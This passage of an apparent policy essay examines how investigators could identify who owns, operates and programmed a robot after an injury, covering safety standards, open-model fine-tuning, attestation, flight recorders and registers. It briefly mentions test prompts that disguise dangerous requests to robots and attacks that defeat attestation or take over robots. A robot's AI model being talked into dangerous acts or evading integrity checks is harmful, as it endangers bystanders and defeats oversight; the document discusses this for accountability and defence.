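
### If the robot were a fixed arm

If the robot were an arm bolted to the floor instead of the humanoid, but ran the same AI model, there would be almost no question whose robot it was. The arm stays at one address, and the company there usually employs the people around it. This case is realistic, since Google says its robot models work on everything from tabletop arms to humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

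There is normally an integrator as well. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is for the company that makes the arm. Part 2 is for the integrator, which has to assess the risks of the finished installation, check that the protective measures work, and give the user instructions. The current edition, published in 2025, added cybersecurity requirements and the detailed rules for people working close to robots, which ISO had published separately.

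An inspector can therefore compare what the arm did with a written description of what it was supposed to do. If the integrator's assessment assumed that nobody could enter the cell while the arm was moving at full speed, the inspector would first need to establish how the visitor got in. A safety controller should stop the arm when the gate opens, whatever movement the AI model has chosen. The model's version therefore matters less than it does for a humanoid, which works without a fence.

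The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and an integrator's assessment goes out of date if the factory later installs a new model without telling the integrator. Accident reporting varies by country. British employers must report an accident at work that sends a visitor to hospital. American federal rules on reporting serious injuries cover employees, so an American warehouse might not have to tell the workplace safety regulator about the visitor's wrist injury.

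People have little trouble naming the parties. In California, for example, a technician who said a Fanuc arm had struck him at Tesla's Fremont factory in 2023 sued both Tesla and Fanuc, already knowing who owned the arm and who had made it.

A register would add little to an investigation like that one, but if insurers and inspectors also used it, it would make deaths involving robots at work easier to count. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, had to find them by searching descriptions of workplace deaths for keywords. The search found 41, and 83 per cent involved stationary robots. Such a register would also help a maker trace arms that had passed through several second-hand dealers.

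The strongest reason to register fixed arms is to trace the AI models they run. If a developer finds that one version sometimes misjudges distance, someone has to work out which factories are using it. A list of arms by serial number wouldn't show that unless owners reported every model update. More than four million industrial robots are in use worldwide, so requiring model developers and integrators to keep lists of the customers they supply with each version would be cheaper than registering every arm.

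### If the warehouse had adapted an open model

Suppose instead that the warehouse downloaded an open model, trained it further on video from its own aisles and installed it on the leased robot. The model's developer wouldn't know the warehouse existed and would have no account, contract or log connected to the robot. The robot maker's update server would show only the version the warehouse had replaced.

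The warehouse would now be the best source of evidence and the company with the most to lose from it. Investigators would need the adapted weights, the original weights, and the recordings the warehouse used for training. Training changes the weights, so a hash would not help them find the original model. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would often identify it, because a short period of further training usually leaves most weights close to their original values. But investigators can make that comparison only if the warehouse hands over the adapted weights.

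Responsibility would shift too, though not always to the warehouse. If the robot swung its arm wide because of the warehouse's training, the maker and the leasing company could argue that the warehouse had created the defect. But the original model might have had the same fault, which would put other warehouses that downloaded it at risk. A download site can warn its visitors about the fault, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

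A robot's behaviour can adapt without anyone training its model. In the test by Artificial Analysis, each language model kept the notes and code it had written during practice and used them in the scored scenes. Two robots with the same model could therefore behave differently because of files that no company had written or checked. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) describes controlling a robot with an unmodified framework for software agents, so a customer may need only ordinary programming tools to set up such a robot. An investigator who copied the model but not these files could fail to reproduce an accident.

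### If the robot were alone in the street

If the humanoid knocks someone over on a pavement and nobody claims it, the first two questions become the difficult ones. A Chinese identity code or an American approval code would lead police to a company, but not to the owner.

Several American states have a simpler scheme for delivery robots. Virginia's 2017 law, for example, requires each one to carry a plate showing a unique number and its owner's name and contact details. An injured person can read these on the spot, without a database or police help. The scheme fails if the owner removes the plate, and a large name is easier to read on a slow, box-shaped robot than on a humanoid walking away.

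A robot in the street also takes instructions from strangers. Google DeepMind has published a set of test prompts that disguise dangerous requests to robots as ordinary ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model, 凤凰网 reported. If a passer-by had talked the robot into running, investigators would want to know what the passer-by had said as well as who owned the robot.

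### Identifying the software

Three proposals could help fill the software column of the table. One, from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), is to give each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, an identifier linked to information about the system and whoever deployed it. For a robot that calls a model over the internet, each request could include the robot's code and the operator's account number. The model developer's log would then connect a movement to a particular robot.

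Software agents already do something similar. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites with a secret key, so a website can check that a visit came from the agent. That is good evidence that a large developer can identify its own traffic. Signing doesn't solve the Rotterdam case, because the model there ran on board and sent no requests to its developer. Even when there is an identifier, it may lead only to whoever opened the account, which could be an integrator with hundreds of customers.

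Signed records of model versions would also cover models that run on the robot itself. The developer calculates a hash for each file in a release and signs a list of the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published tools for doing this in 2025. When the maker's server installs the release, it could add a signed entry to a log, recording the robot, the hash and the time. If a public service keeps the log and lets companies add entries but not change or delete them, the maker can't quietly rewrite an entry after an accident.

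Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission. Website certificates are public documents, whereas a robot maker might not want competitors to see how often it updates its fleet. Publishing only the hashes would protect most of that information. The larger weakness is that the log shows only which version the server sent. The installation could have failed, or the warehouse could have replaced the model an hour later.

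Remote attestation checks the robot itself. It depends on a security chip with a secret key that the chip never reveals, and it works in five steps:

1. When the robot starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The last hash covers the AI model's weights.
2. The chip combines the hashes into one running value, using the rule: new value = hash(old value, latest hash). A change to any file produces a different final value.
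3. A computer belonging to the maker or a regulator sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the final value. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
5. The computer checks the signature and compares the value with the one expected for the approved version.

The burden on the robot is small. A model with three billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a processor that hashes 1 gigabyte a second would finish in about six seconds. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want proof of what a rented server is running.

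An accident investigator would need attestations from before the accident. If the maker reinstalled the old model afterwards, a later check would correctly show the old model. The robot would have to request an attestation every time it started and store the result where the maker couldn't change it. The check also covers only what its designers chose to measure, so a robot that reads its own notes from an unmeasured folder would pass whatever the notes contained.

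The person holding the robot can also attack the chip. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from server processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack required physical access, which a robot's owner has. A month earlier, other researchers had shown that someone within Bluetooth range could take control of several Unitree robots, including the G1. An intruder who gets in after start-up can change what the robot does without changing the stored value. Attestation is therefore good for detecting a careless update or a crude replacement, but weaker against a skilled attacker.

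### A flight recorder for robots

Knowing the version doesn't show what happened at 10:40. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and the robot's decisions with the time of each.

Storage is no longer a serious obstacle to recording what a robot does. The G1 in the Artificial Analysis test has 29 joints. Storing four 4-byte values for each joint, such as position, speed and force, 500 times a second would take about 0.8 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video at 4 megabits a second would add 1.8 gigabytes an hour. An eight-hour shift would take about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

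The recording period matters more. California's rule for driverless cars covers the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Rotterdam case, 30 seconds would include the turn but miss the instruction from Manila two minutes earlier. Car recorders also detect a crash by a sudden change in speed, and a robot's arm can break a wrist without slowing much. Continuous recording, with the oldest data overwritten after a few days, would avoid both problems.

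Even a complete recording may not show why a neural network produced a movement. Investigators could try replaying the movement by giving the same model the same camera images and checking whether the arm swings the same way. Many robot models start each movement from random numbers, so the recorder would have to save those too. If the updated model reproduces the swing and the previous version doesn't, the update is probably the cause. If both versions reproduce it, the instruction from Manila becomes a more likely cause.

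Some systems run more than one model. In July 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate, pretrained controller. The two can come from different companies. A recorder that stored only the joint movements couldn't show whether the language model sent a bad command or the controller carried out a good one badly, so it should also store the messages between them.

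The main objection to recorders is privacy. A recorder in a warehouse films workers all day, and one in a home films a family. Employers could use the recordings to time people's breaks. Encrypting the recordings so that they can be opened only after an injury would reduce that risk, but someone would have to hold the key. The maker is the wrong choice because it may be a defendant. An insurer or a public accident investigator would have less reason to suppress the evidence.

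### Should every mobile robot be on a register?

One argument for registering every mobile robot is that robots move between settings. The warehouse humanoid could spend next year in a shopping centre and the year after in someone's home. A register that covers only public places would have to add the robot when it moved into one, while a register of all robots would already have its history. Registering every robot would also make owners easier to reach about recalls, as registration does for car owners.

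Exemptions also change what companies build. The drone that hit the firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles weighed 249 grams, just under the weight at which drones must be registered. A weight limit for robots would probably lead companies to build models just below it.

But a universal register would consist mostly of robot vacuums. The American import ban's definition, for example, starts at 2 kilograms and so covers household cleaning robots. Companies ship about 20 million robot vacuums a year worldwide. If each buyer spent ten minutes registering, that would take more than 3 million hours a year. Police would need few of the entries, and many would be out of date, because people rarely report throwing away an appliance.

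The loss of privacy would also fall mainly on people whose robots are unlikely to hurt anyone. A list of household robots would show who owns a machine with cameras, and perhaps who needs help at home. Beijing announced a ban on possessing drones months after owners had to register them, which shows how a government can use a register in ways owners didn't expect.

Under either option, someone who plans to use a robot for theft or an attack won't register it, or will copy a genuine code. Extending China's drone rule to robots, so that an unregistered one won't start, would catch more people than a legal duty to register alone. But it would also give every maker a remote switch for its customers' robots, and a skilled person could probably remove the lock.

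Limiting the register to larger robots would be a sensible compromise if regulators measured the danger better than the American import ban does. European drone rules offer a precedent, since they require operators to register if a drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 60 centimetres would release about 206 joules. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second carries about 0.2 joules. An energy limit would easily separate the two, and a company couldn't avoid it just by trimming a few grams.

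Limiting it to public places would protect homes and avoid duplicating the records that workplaces already keep. But someone would have to notice when a robot moves between a public place and a home or workplace. A leasing company could do this for its robots, since it writes a new contract each time one changes hands. A private owner who takes a household humanoid out in public would have to know about the rule, and many wouldn't.

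Whichever robots the register covers, it should name the operator as well as the owner. If the Rotterdam robot's entry named only the Irish leasing company, an inspector would be sent to an office where no robots are kept. Leases can last only a few weeks, so the operator's name would need updating far more often than the details in a car's entry. Fining the leasing company for outdated entries would probably keep the register more accurate than requiring each short-term customer to update it.
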